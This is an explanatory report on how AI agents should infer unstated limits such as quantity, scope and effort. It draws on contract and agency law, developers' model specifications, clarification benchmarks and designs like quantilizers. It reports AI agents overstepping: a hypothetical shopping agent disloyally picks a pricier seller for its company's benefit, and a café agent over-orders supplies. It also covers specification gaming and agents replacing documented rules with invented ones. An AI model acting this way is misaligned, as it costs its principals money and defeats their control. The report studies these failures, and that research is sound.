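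*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models this trade-off mathematically. A principal hires an agent and can fine the agent only with evidence that it broke the contract. The principal pays front-end costs, such as drafting, for every distinction in the contract, whether or not it ever matters. Back-end costs, such as gathering evidence, arise only after the agent has acted. If there are only back-end costs, even large ones, the best contract is complete, with a separate obligation for every case. But if there are even small front-end costs, the best contract distinguishes a limited number of effort levels and allows many different actions within each.

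The benefit of greater precision shrinks faster than its cost. Suppose a contract already distinguishes two levels of effort a distance t apart, and the principal considers adding one halfway between them. The benefit is at most proportional to t³, because the agent's effort was already close to ideal. The drafting cost is proportional to t², because the drafter has to distinguish all the actions just above the new level from all those just below it. If the first such addition brings a benefit of 100 and costs 20, halving the gap reduces these to 12.5 and 5. Halving it again reduces them to about 1.6 and 1.3. After a third halving, the benefit would be about 0.2 and the cost 0.3, so the principal should stop before adding that level.

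Corrao and colleagues also find an upper limit on the number of levels. This limit does not depend on how quickly extra effort adds value, so a contract worth billions can be as vague as a small one.

The model explains why a contract would have few levels of effort better than it explains why the boundary of a level would be unclear. "Run at least three campaigns" is a coarse term because it allows many kinds of campaign, but both sides know what would break it. With "best efforts", they may not know what would break the promise until a judge decides. Scott and Triantis's account fits this kind of vagueness more closely. *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, by Gennaioli and Ponzetto, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that includes biased judges and opportunistic litigants, in which the best contract is vague even when the courts are very imperfect.

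AI could change these costs. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, points out that language models can draft clauses for unusual cases very cheaply, which should lead to more complete contracts. Rinehart also doubts that a court would accept an AI system's logs or explanations as proof of a breach. If Corrao and colleagues are right, cheaper drafting would let contracts specify more levels of effort, but contracts would remain incomplete as long as each distinction still costs something. Instructions to an agent would remain incomplete for a similar reason. A user can type "search thoroughly" in a second, but listing how many searches to run for each kind of question could take more time than the answer is worth.

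## Whose expectations count: agency law and the written rules for AI models

Every case so far involves two companies with opposing interests. When the wire factory gains by ordering extra coils, its supplier loses the same amount. An AI agent that collects sources for a user should be working for that user, not bargaining against them, so one could object that rules for keeping buyers and sellers honest are of little use for guiding the agent.

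A separate body of law, agency law, covers people who act for someone else, such as brokers, lawyers and purchasing managers. Its standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which contains the main sections, defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship" in which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A fiduciary has to act loyally for the other person's benefit. This is stricter than good faith, which lets a buyer put its own business first if its reasons are honest.

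Agency law also changes whose expectations set the limit. The court in *Orange and Rockland* considered what the buyer and the seller had both expected. Between a principal and an agent, the limit depends on what the principal wants, as far as the agent can reasonably tell.

### What an instruction authorizes

The online law textbook Open Casebook quotes the main rule, section 2.02(1). An agent has authority to take any action "designated or implied" in what the principal has communicated, and any action "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The textbook's example is a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need express permission to use a half-inch socket and turn it counterclockwise, but the request doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering brake parts is a less clear case, but the mechanic probably has authority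 to do so if the repair needs them.

An agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. A principal's private wish doesn't limit that authority if the agent had no way of knowing about it, and the agent can't extend its authority by reading the instruction in an odd way. Under section 3.09, authority ends if new circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, even if the principal never withdraws the instruction.

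Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, similarly extends an agent's authority to everything reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes, unless there are clear signs that the principal meant to grant less. An agent whose principal is silent about the details therefore has some freedom to choose them, whereas in *Airboss* a purchase order with no quantity term bound nobody to any quantity.

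An agent with this freedom still has two duties. Section 8.09 requires it to stay within its authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.11, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), requires it to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows the principal would want or that matter to its duties.

Kolt explains that Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, treats the duty of loyalty as a benchmark for interpreting instructions. An agent may not use a gap in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents. DeMott also notes that principals sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because the agent's training will put it in a better position to decide when the time comes. An agent may sometimes have to ask what the principal meant, but frequent questions defeat part of the purpose of delegating.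 She also considers the harder question of whether an agent can ignore a known preference that it thinks is misguided and that makes no financial difference to the principal.

### Stocking up before winter

Suppose a hardware store owner tells a purchasing agent in October to "stock up before winter". The store sold 380, 420 and 400 bags of road salt in the last three winters and has 60 bags left. The supplier charges $8 a bag and sells it in pallets of 50.

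The agent can reasonably expect to need about 400 bags. With 60 in stock, it needs 340 more, so it orders seven pallets, or 350 bags, for $2,800. Its authority also covers incidental steps such as choosing a supplier and arranging delivery. It probably doesn't cover renting a warehouse or signing a three-year supply contract, although either would help the store stock up.

Now suppose the supplier offers to sell 2,000 bags at $5 each. They would last about five winters and save $6,000 compared with buying them at $8. A loyal agent should tell the owner about the offer and not accept it without approval, even if it thinks the owner would be delighted. The instruction was about one winter, the order would cost $10,000, and the owner may have nowhere to keep the salt. If the owner is away and the offer expires that evening, the agent should probably let it lapse, since the store can manage without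 the discount.

Later events can change the right amount. If forecasters predict a severe winter, the agent could reasonably order eight or nine pallets. If the owner announces that the store will close at Christmas, the agent's authority to buy a full winter's supply has probably ended.

Under section 2-306 of the Code, past sales protect a supplier from an order that is too large. Here the supplier would be happy to sell 2,000 bags, and past sales matter to the agent only as evidence of what the owner wants. Better evidence can replace them. If a rival store has just closed, for example, the owner may well want more salt than ever. Unlike a buyer with a fixed-price contract, the hardware store also has to pay more when the market price rises, so its agent has a reason to buy less or to ask first.

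If the agent orders the 2,000 bags anyway, the supplier's expectations also matter. Under the American Law Institute's rule on apparent authority, the store may have to pay if the supplier reasonably believed that the agent had permission and the owner's own conduct, such as giving the agent the title of head buyer, created that belief. The owner could then try to recover the loss from the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the smaller example of an agent authorized to spend up to $100 on overnight mail. If the agent spends $150, it may owe the principal the extra $50.

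### Applying agency law to AI agents

According to the Restatement, a computer program is not currently an agent in the legal sense, so Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents without claiming that it already binds them. In Kolt's main example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say what to sell, who to sell it to or how to advertise. A rule against breaking the law would help, but it would leave most of these choices open. Kolt suggests giving such agents a general duty of loyalty, and possibly training them to be uncertain about what their principals want so that they ask more often.

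Some of the duties are hard to transfer to AI models. A human agent has to report what they know or should know, but researchers can't yet say reliably what an AI model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. The problem is less serious for facts that leave a record. For instance, the supplier's offer of cheap salt would appear in the agent's messages, so a developer could check whether the agent told the owner about it.

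Loyalty raises a different problem. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that build and run them do have interests. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a user asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

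Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the paper argues that these aims do not clearly rule out such a purchase. It claims that computer science has under-theorized loyalty. It says the same of third parties, because computer scientists usually consider only the agent and the person who sets its goal. A seller, for example, needs to know who is behind an order and whether that person can pay. Some bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses the sale and has no customer to hold responsible. The paper recommends that developers expand helpfulness to include loyalty, and honesty to include disclosing who the principal is.

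The paper expresses less concern about agents that buy too much. It predicts that payment systems will block purchases far beyond a user's means, and notes that a card company can often reverse a mistaken one. These safeguards should deal with the most extreme cases, but a credit limit shows how much someone can pay, which may be far more than they want to spend. A store that wants $2,800 of salt may have a credit limit well above $10,000. The paper also mentions a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, a charge few card companies would refuse.

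Both works belong to a larger research program that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls legal alignment. (Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", is one of the paper's 17 authors.) The paper describes three ways to use law in designing AI systems. Developers can train a system to obey the content of legal rules, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide its reasoning, or borrow legal structures that manage relationships between people. Agency law is mainly an example of borrowing a structure, but interpretation matters too. A judge who kept to the ordinary meaning of "stock up" might accept almost any large order, while one who considered the instruction's purpose would ask how much salt the store could sell.

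Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches should add to. They also criticize the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, arguing that private companies write them with little public involvement and that they offer few tools for resolving ambiguity compared with centuries of court decisions. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the newer versions are longer and more detailed.

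### What the developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, is the most explicit about how to read a request. It says Claude should interpret what people ask for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want changes to its content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. The first example illustrates a minimum for how much Claude should do and the second a maximum, and both depend on what a reasonable reader would think the person wanted.

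The constitution also covers preferences that a user might never think to mention, such as keeping a program in the same programming language. These are close to what this discussion calls implied bounds. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point it out but not necessarily fix it, just as the purchasing agent should report the cheap salt without buying it. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It can object to how a user wants something done but should respect the user's wishes. This largely resolves DeMott's question about misguided preferences in favor of the principal.

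Askell and colleagues also partly address third parties. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Loyalty is more complicated because Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" that build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Operators usually get more trust than users but cannot override certain user protections. Claude should also assume that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a human agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each side about the other. A shopper who uses a store's assistant probably realizes that it works for the store, but may not know which products the store has told it to promote.

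OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In September 2025 the company added two principles for agents, which it summarizes in its *Model Release Notes*. The first is that an agent should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. The scope includes permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs, and OpenAI compares it to a consultant's "Scope of Work". The second is that an agent should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones. A purchasing agent could do this by choosing a supplier that accepts returns, or by ordering four pallets now and three in December. OpenAI (2025) explained in the October version of the Spec that controlling side effects reduces the damage when a model makes a mistake.

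OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same idea to underspecified instructions. It calls for agents to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". It also describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. That commitment addresses disloyalty in which OpenAI profits at the user's expense, but doesn't obviously cover disloyalty by a business that builds a shopping agent on OpenAI's models.

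The company reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. The hardware store's past sales play roughly the same role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 principles are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

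### Which of these rules are defaults

Some of the developers' rules work like the Code's default rules, which the parties can change, while others are closer to rules of interpretation or to mandatory law.

| Developer's rule | Can an operator or user change it? | Closest legal equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same programming language (Anthropic) | Yes, by asking for another | Default rule |
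| Claude's adjustable behaviors (Anthropic) | Operators can within Anthropic's limits, and users within the operator's | Default rule, with limits on who can change it |
| "Guideline" rules, the lowest of five levels (OpenAI) | Yes, since user instructions rank higher | Default rule |
| Read requests neither too literally nor too liberally (Anthropic) | Clearer wording leaves it less to do | Rule of interpretation |
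| Act within an agreed scope (OpenAI) | They can agree on a wider scope | Duty to stay within authority |
| Hard constraints (Anthropic) and "Root" rules (OpenAI) | No | Mandatory rule |

OpenAI's rule about an agreed scope requires the agent to look for a limit that the user has already accepted. It is the easiest of the rules to mistake for a default like Section 2-306, which supplies a missing limit. If the owner of the hardware store has never discussed quantities, the agent has to infer an implicit agreement from the circumstances, and the rule provides no method for doing so.

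The rules also differ in who writes them. A legislature or court that sets a default for sales contracts is usually neither the buyer nor the seller. Anthropic, however, writes Claude's defaults and is also the principal that Claude should generally trust most. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company does not intend the document to be "a rigid legal document", so it would be a mistake to expect it to be as precise as a statute.

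For purchases, OpenAI relies partly on express approval. Its *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a payment feature introduced in November. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total, and authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The hardware store owner would presumably notice a bill for $10,000 and refuse it. But the agent still has to decide how many bags to put in the order, and a busy owner might approve ten pallets without checking whether seven would be enough.

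## A procedure for inferring a limit from an instruction

Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to "order more paper" and then goes into a meeting. The agent has to choose a quantity, and the court decisions suggest a sensible sequence of steps. Judges look first for a quantity the parties wrote down, then for a baseline in their estimates or past dealings, and only then ask how far an order may depart from that baseline. Agency law adds a duty to tell the principal what they would want to know.

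This report proposes the six steps below to turn this sequence into a procedure for an AI agent. They are not an established method. Steps 3 and 4 come from inventory theory, because courts rarely put probabilities on the amount the parties had in mind.

1. Look for a stated amount.
2. If there is none, find a baseline in past requests, the context or ordinary practice.
3. Form a probability distribution over the amount that the principal wants.
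4. Weigh the cost of too much against the cost of too little, and choose an amount.
5. Act on that amount, act on part of it, or ask.
6. Report the limit assumed.

### Finding the baseline

The manager may have stated an amount outside the request, such as in a monthly budget or a rule against storing more than 30 boxes. Like a credit limit, though, these figures are maximums and don't show how much the manager wants.

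If nobody stated an amount, the best evidence is often in the records. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, looked at 100 sessions between users and coding agents. In 56%, the first instruction left out something the task turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, 52% of which an agent could have inferred from the project itself.

Agents are not yet good at this. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction covered two at most, and the agent could discover the rest from code, records or test runs. In their main example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The logs show that the timed-out payments had usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Eight leading models succeeded on the first attempt 53 to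 67 percentage points less often with the short instruction than with a complete one. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

Most failures came after the agent had the evidence. In a review of 100 failed attempts, Liu and colleagues found 25 in which the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it made up. In another 21, the agent ran a test that revealed the problem but never fixed it. Only five failed mainly because the agent never ran the decisive test. Agents prompted to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt than agents prompted to treat it as complete. These tasks involve missing requirements, not missing amounts, but an agent that misreads a payment log could easily misread a purchase history too.

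### Choosing a number

Suppose the manager's past orders center on 10 boxes but vary a lot. A lognormal distribution suits amounts like this because it never goes below zero and makes doubling as likely as halving. With a median of 10 and a spread (sigma) of 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that the manager wants between 6 and 16 boxes, and about a 1 in 40 chance that the manager wants more than 27.

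The rule for step 4 comes from a standard problem in operations research, in which a newsvendor decides how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Let u be the cost of each unit too few and o the cost of each unit too many. If the agent has q boxes in the order and considers one more, the extra box saves u if the manager wants more than q, and wastes o otherwise. Adding boxes therefore pays as long as u × P(wanted > q) is greater than o × P(wanted ≤ q). The two sides balance when

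P(wanted ≤ q) = u / (u + o).

So the agent should order the quantity at the u/(u + o) quantile of the distribution. For the paper, this is 10 × e^(0.5z), where z is the u/(u + o) quantile of the standard normal distribution.

| Relative costs | u/(u + o) | Boxes to order |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra box costs 99 times as much as each missing box | 0.01 | about 3 |
| Each extra box costs 3 times as much | 0.25 | about 7 |
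| Equal costs | 0.50 | 10 |
| Each missing box costs 3 times as much as each extra box | 0.75 | about 14 |

An office with no storage space and a supplier that refuses returns might be in the second row, while a law firm with a filing deadline might be in the last. A ratio of 99 is extreme for paper but reasonable for deleting old files, since a user can easily delete a few more later but may never get one back. At that ratio, the agent goes only as far as it is 99% sure the user wants. (The similarly named quantilizer, which the next section covers along with impact penalties, limits how hard an agent optimizes and doesn't estimate what a user wants.)

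A loyal agent has to use the principal's costs here, not its developer's. The formula assumes that being ten boxes short is ten times as bad as being one short, which is wrong if the office can borrow one box from next door but has to stop work if it is ten short. In that case the agent has to compare the expected costs of several order sizes directly.

Language models should probably not do this calculation by intuition. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave several models ordering problems with a known best answer. When that answer was 225 units, GPT-4 ordered 182 on average. When a lower profit margin reduced the best answer to 75, GPT-4 still ordered 175. People made the same kind of mistake, but their orders fell from 177 to 134. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests models as inventory managers, notes that average demand and recent demand are natural anchors. People usually start from such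 an anchor and adjust toward the best order. Newer models may do better, and an agent that can run code can compute the quantile exactly. It still has to estimate u and o, but a mistake there has only a moderate effect. If the agent thinks extra boxes cost three times as much as missing ones when the costs are really equal, it orders 7 boxes instead of 10.

### Acting, acting in part or asking

A question is worth asking when it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose each extra box costs the manager $3 and each missing box costs $1. The agent's best guess is 7 boxes, with an expected loss of about $5.90. If the manager can give the exact number, asking eliminates that loss, so the question is worth asking if the interruption costs less than $5.90. But if past orders had hardly varied (a sigma of 0.1), the expected loss would be only about $1.20, and a question that took $2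 of the manager's time would not be worth asking. A vague answer such as "a bit more than usual" would be worth less than an exact one.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a method for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely answers, estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score if that score is positive, and otherwise acts.

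Dong and colleagues compared this method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence is high enough. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did less well when the penalty for each question was high. In a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the method when the penalty was 0.05, against 3.65 with the best alternative. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96 with the method and would have scored zero by never asking. One possible reason is that the models' probabilities were unreliable, especially for diagnosis, which could make a question look more useful than it was.

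The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a purchasing agent that is missing a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can search earlier orders, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the specification. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the specification is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 14% chance.

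How long the agent should keep searching depends on how bad it is to interrupt the manager. In the same example, an agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay. If it is as bad as eight periods, the agent should ask after three failed searches. Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent with other work can have reason to ask sooner, because the manager can reply while the agent does that work. An agent that still has to compare paper prices could send its question first and compare prices while it waits.

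Carrying out part of the instruction is often a good compromise. The agent could order 3 boxes, which the manager almost certainly wants, and ask about the rest. The office can add to a small order more easily than it can return a large one, so this works well unless the supplier charges for each delivery.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that delay can make an answer less useful. The study removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On a set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through succeeded on 78% of tasks in at least one of three tries, compared with 50% for those that learned it 30% of the way through and 40% for those that never did. Information about a missing limit or threshold stayed useful longer. On software tasks, agents that learned it 90% of the way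 through succeeded on 68%, compared with 56% for those that never did. The samples were small, and an agent can revise code more easily than a delivered order. For purchases, the natural deadline for a question is just before payment.

In step 6, the agent tells the manager that it ordered 7 boxes, fewer than the roughly 10 in past orders, because the supplier doesn't accept returns. The manager can then correct the number or the reasoning, and the correction becomes part of the next baseline. Like a mild penalty default, a low assumed amount might also encourage the manager to state a number next time.

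### Whether agents notice the gap

An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can use any of these rules. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 fully described software problems and used GPT-4o to write a vaguer version of each. Agents worked from the full description, the vague one, or the vague one with a simulated user they had to question. Asking raised success rates by up to 74% compared with the vague description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-description success rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

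In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of complete and vague problem descriptions and let them decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague problems and asked needless ones on 8% of the complete problems. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. The same prompt led Llama to ask questions on 93% of the complete problems, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any under any prompt. Stronger encouragement therefore helped only a model that could already distinguish vague problems from complete ones.

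The agents that asked good questions usually explored first. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code and then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about things it could not find there. Qwen, when required to ask, asked about six questions straight away and learned only slightly more. This supports searching for a baseline before deciding whether to ask.

More recent models still struggle when they discover the gaps only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 software and database tasks with three to five gaps each. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to ask for the missing pieces, it solved 39.3%, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 86.0% to 17.3%. Results on the software tasks were worse. The test is strict. An agent fails if it leaves a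 single gap unresolved, and by design it can neither look up the answers nor guess them. Many real gaps leave more room for error, and a manager who gets 9 boxes instead of 10 may not notice.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included some of these more forgiving gaps. The researchers removed details from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on them to see which omissions mattered. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47% without the details and recovered to 78% when the model could ask for them. They also found that vague wording can cause more trouble than leaving a detail out, perhaps because an omission is easier to notice. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess. "More paper" could have a similar effect because it sounds like an amount.

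Some newer methods try to choose better questions. *CONTRA* (2026) searches widely for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change the code the agent writes. In tests with four coding agents and a limit of five questions, it balanced finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than three other methods did, whichever agent was used. The same filter would be useful for quantities. If the supplier sells paper only in pallets of 40 boxes, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the manager wants 8 or 12.

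### Where the procedure goes wrong

The most basic failure is losing the baseline. In 2026 the startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge of a small café in Stockholm. The company told it to make a profit and work out the operational details itself. Brooks (2026) reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When old orders dropped out of the window, Mona lost track of them. A permanent purchase log that the agent had to check before ordering would probably have prevented some of the excess orders.

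An agent can misjudge an order even with a complete log of past orders. If the office printed a long report in each of the last few months, the manager's orders might center on 20 boxes instead of 10. Every quantile doubles with the median, so the cautious order rises from 7 boxes to 14. The formula can't detect that the past orders were unusual, and the more regular they were, the more certain the agent will be. The agent has to ask what caused the past amounts, as judges do when a buyer's requirements jump, and whether that cause still applies.

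When an agent has only ordinary practice to go on, as it may for a new kind of task, it should use a much wider distribution. Raising sigma to 1 lowers the cautious order from 7 boxes to about 5 but more than doubles the expected loss, from $5.90 to about $13.40, so asking a question is much more likely to be worthwhile. Ordinary practice can also be wrong for the case at hand. Many cafés need eggs, but Mona bought 120 for a café with no stove to cook them on, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

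Users sometimes want far more than usual. Suppose the manager needs 40 boxes for a mailing. Under the distribution, the probability of a need that large is about 0.3%, so the agent orders 7 and leaves the office 33 short. It might have avoided this by checking the calendar or asking why the manager wanted paper now. If the manager then asks for 40, the agent should order 40. A seller could object to a disproportionate order to avoid losses, but the agent has no losses of its own, so an unusual number is at most a reason to check for a typing mistake.

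An agent that tries to avoid all these errors may ask too many questions. In the tool-use tasks of Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of trials and gained less than half as much from each question as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in 73%. Trinh and colleagues penalize excessive questions in their scoring. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%, because 8% of its questions are relevant.

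Models can ask fewer questions when they learn that interruptions are a burden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive. The improvement from asking fell by about a third, from 25.6 points to 16.7. The burden is harder to estimate when one person oversees several agents, because each question also delays the answers to the other agents. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a method that accounts for these delays reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

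Finally, an agent can exceed a sensible total through steps that each look proportionate. PYMNTS reported that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. If the paper agent applies the formula afresh each time it rereads the instruction, it could order 7 boxes ten times, for a total of 70. Its orders can also grow if it uses its own past orders as the baseline. If each order is 20% larger than the last, the agent will be ordering about six times the original amount after ten increases.

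To prevent this, the agent should count everything it does under one instruction against a single limit, including any partial orders from step 5. It should build its baseline only from amounts that the manager chose or knowingly accepted. If it divides the work among other agents, they need to share that limit, because fifty agents that each run three searches run 150 in total.

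## Building a limit into an agent's objective and training

The procedure for ordering paper relies on the agent stopping once it has placed a sensible order. Whether it stops depends on its objective, the result that its training and instructions lead it to pursue. Giving the agent a number is not enough to make it stop.

Suppose a developer scores an agent 1 if it makes at least 1,000 paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. The agent makes 1,000, counts them, and is 99% sure it has enough. A recount that raises its confidence to 99.9% adds 0.009 to its expected score, and another that raises it to 99.99% adds 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if recounting carries no penalty, the agent should recount forever. Bostrom made the original version of this argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he worried that a superintelligent agent would keep building equipment to check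 its work. Asking for exactly 1,000 clips doesn't help, since the agent can doubt that count too.

The agent will stop if its objective includes a penalty for recounting. Say the task is worth 100 and each recount subtracts 2. Raising the agent's confidence from 99% to 99.9% is worth 0.9, which is less than the penalty, so it should not recount the clips. Going from 90% to 99% would be worth 9, so a less confident agent should recount once. The joint-gain measure of best efforts follows the same reasoning.

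However, the penalty has to cover every way of becoming more certain. If it applies to the agent's own recounts but not to other people's time, the agent may ask the whole office to count paperclips. Someone also has to estimate the 100 and the 2, because a user who types "make 1,000 paperclips" provides neither figure.

### Caps and thresholds

Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that don't push a score as high as it will go. The five below all predate today's language models. In the table, U is the score the developer wrote down, which probably omits some of what the developer wants.

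| Design | Rule | Closest legal idea |
|---|---|---|
| Capped utility | Maximize the expected value of min(U, c) | A ceiling |
| Satisficing | Take any action whose expected U is at least t | Adequate effort |
| Quantilizer | Choose at random from the top fraction q of normal behavior, ranked by U | Normal practice |
| Impact penalty | Maximize U − λ × (change to the surroundings) | Harm to others |
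| Inverse reward design | Treat U as evidence of the score the developer intended | Intent |

With a capped utility, results above the cap c add nothing to the agent's score. This resembles the ceiling in section 2-306, but it limits the reward rather than the quantity. Suppose the cap is 1,000 good paperclips and one in a hundred is faulty. An agent that makes 1,030 will almost certainly have 1,000 good ones. Making 30,000 would earn practically the same score, and the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer 1,030. The developer could make the score fall above 1,000, but the agent would still have a reason to keep recounting to be more certain of the total.

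The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way people settle for an option that is good enough. A paperclip agent with a threshold of 0.99 can stop after its first count, much as one adequate course of action will probably do under the English view of "reasonable endeavours". But a satisficing rule accepts anything above the threshold, including seizing a wire factory or starting a second program that makes as many clips as possible. The agent's safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers its options. A human worker usually considers easy and familiar options first, and courts judge effort by what a reasonable person would do.

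### Staying close to normal practice

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) avoids some of these problems by starting from normal behavior. Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it accidentally causes a crash.

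A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under normal behavior, such as how office managers usually order paper. It ranks the actions by their utility U, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among those at random in proportion to D. If q is 0.1, the agent in effect copies a random order from the best tenth of the orders managers usually place.

Discarding the other nine-tenths and scaling up what remains multiplies the probability of any action by at most 10, or 1/q in general. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that U leaves out, which is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

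Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of normal behavior. Suppose one normal order in 10,000 is a disaster that costs $20,000, for an average of $2 per order. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most $20. This holds even if the disastrous order ranks first under U, in which case an agent that always picked the top-ranked order would lose $20,000.

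The Code also compares an order with normal practice, but it limits the quantity ordered, while 1/q limits how much the order's probability can increase. If office managers order 500 boxes on rare occasions, the quantilizer can too, up to ten times as often.

The guarantee holds only if the things U leaves out are all costs. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what happens when some are benefits. Suppose half of normal orders bring a hidden benefit of $100 and the other half a hidden loss of $100. Normal behavior looks harmless because the average is zero, but if U ranks the loss-making half higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 loses $100 every time. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating the base behavior keeps any guarantee.

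Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximize those points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when q was 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task with a theoretical guarantee, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would help.

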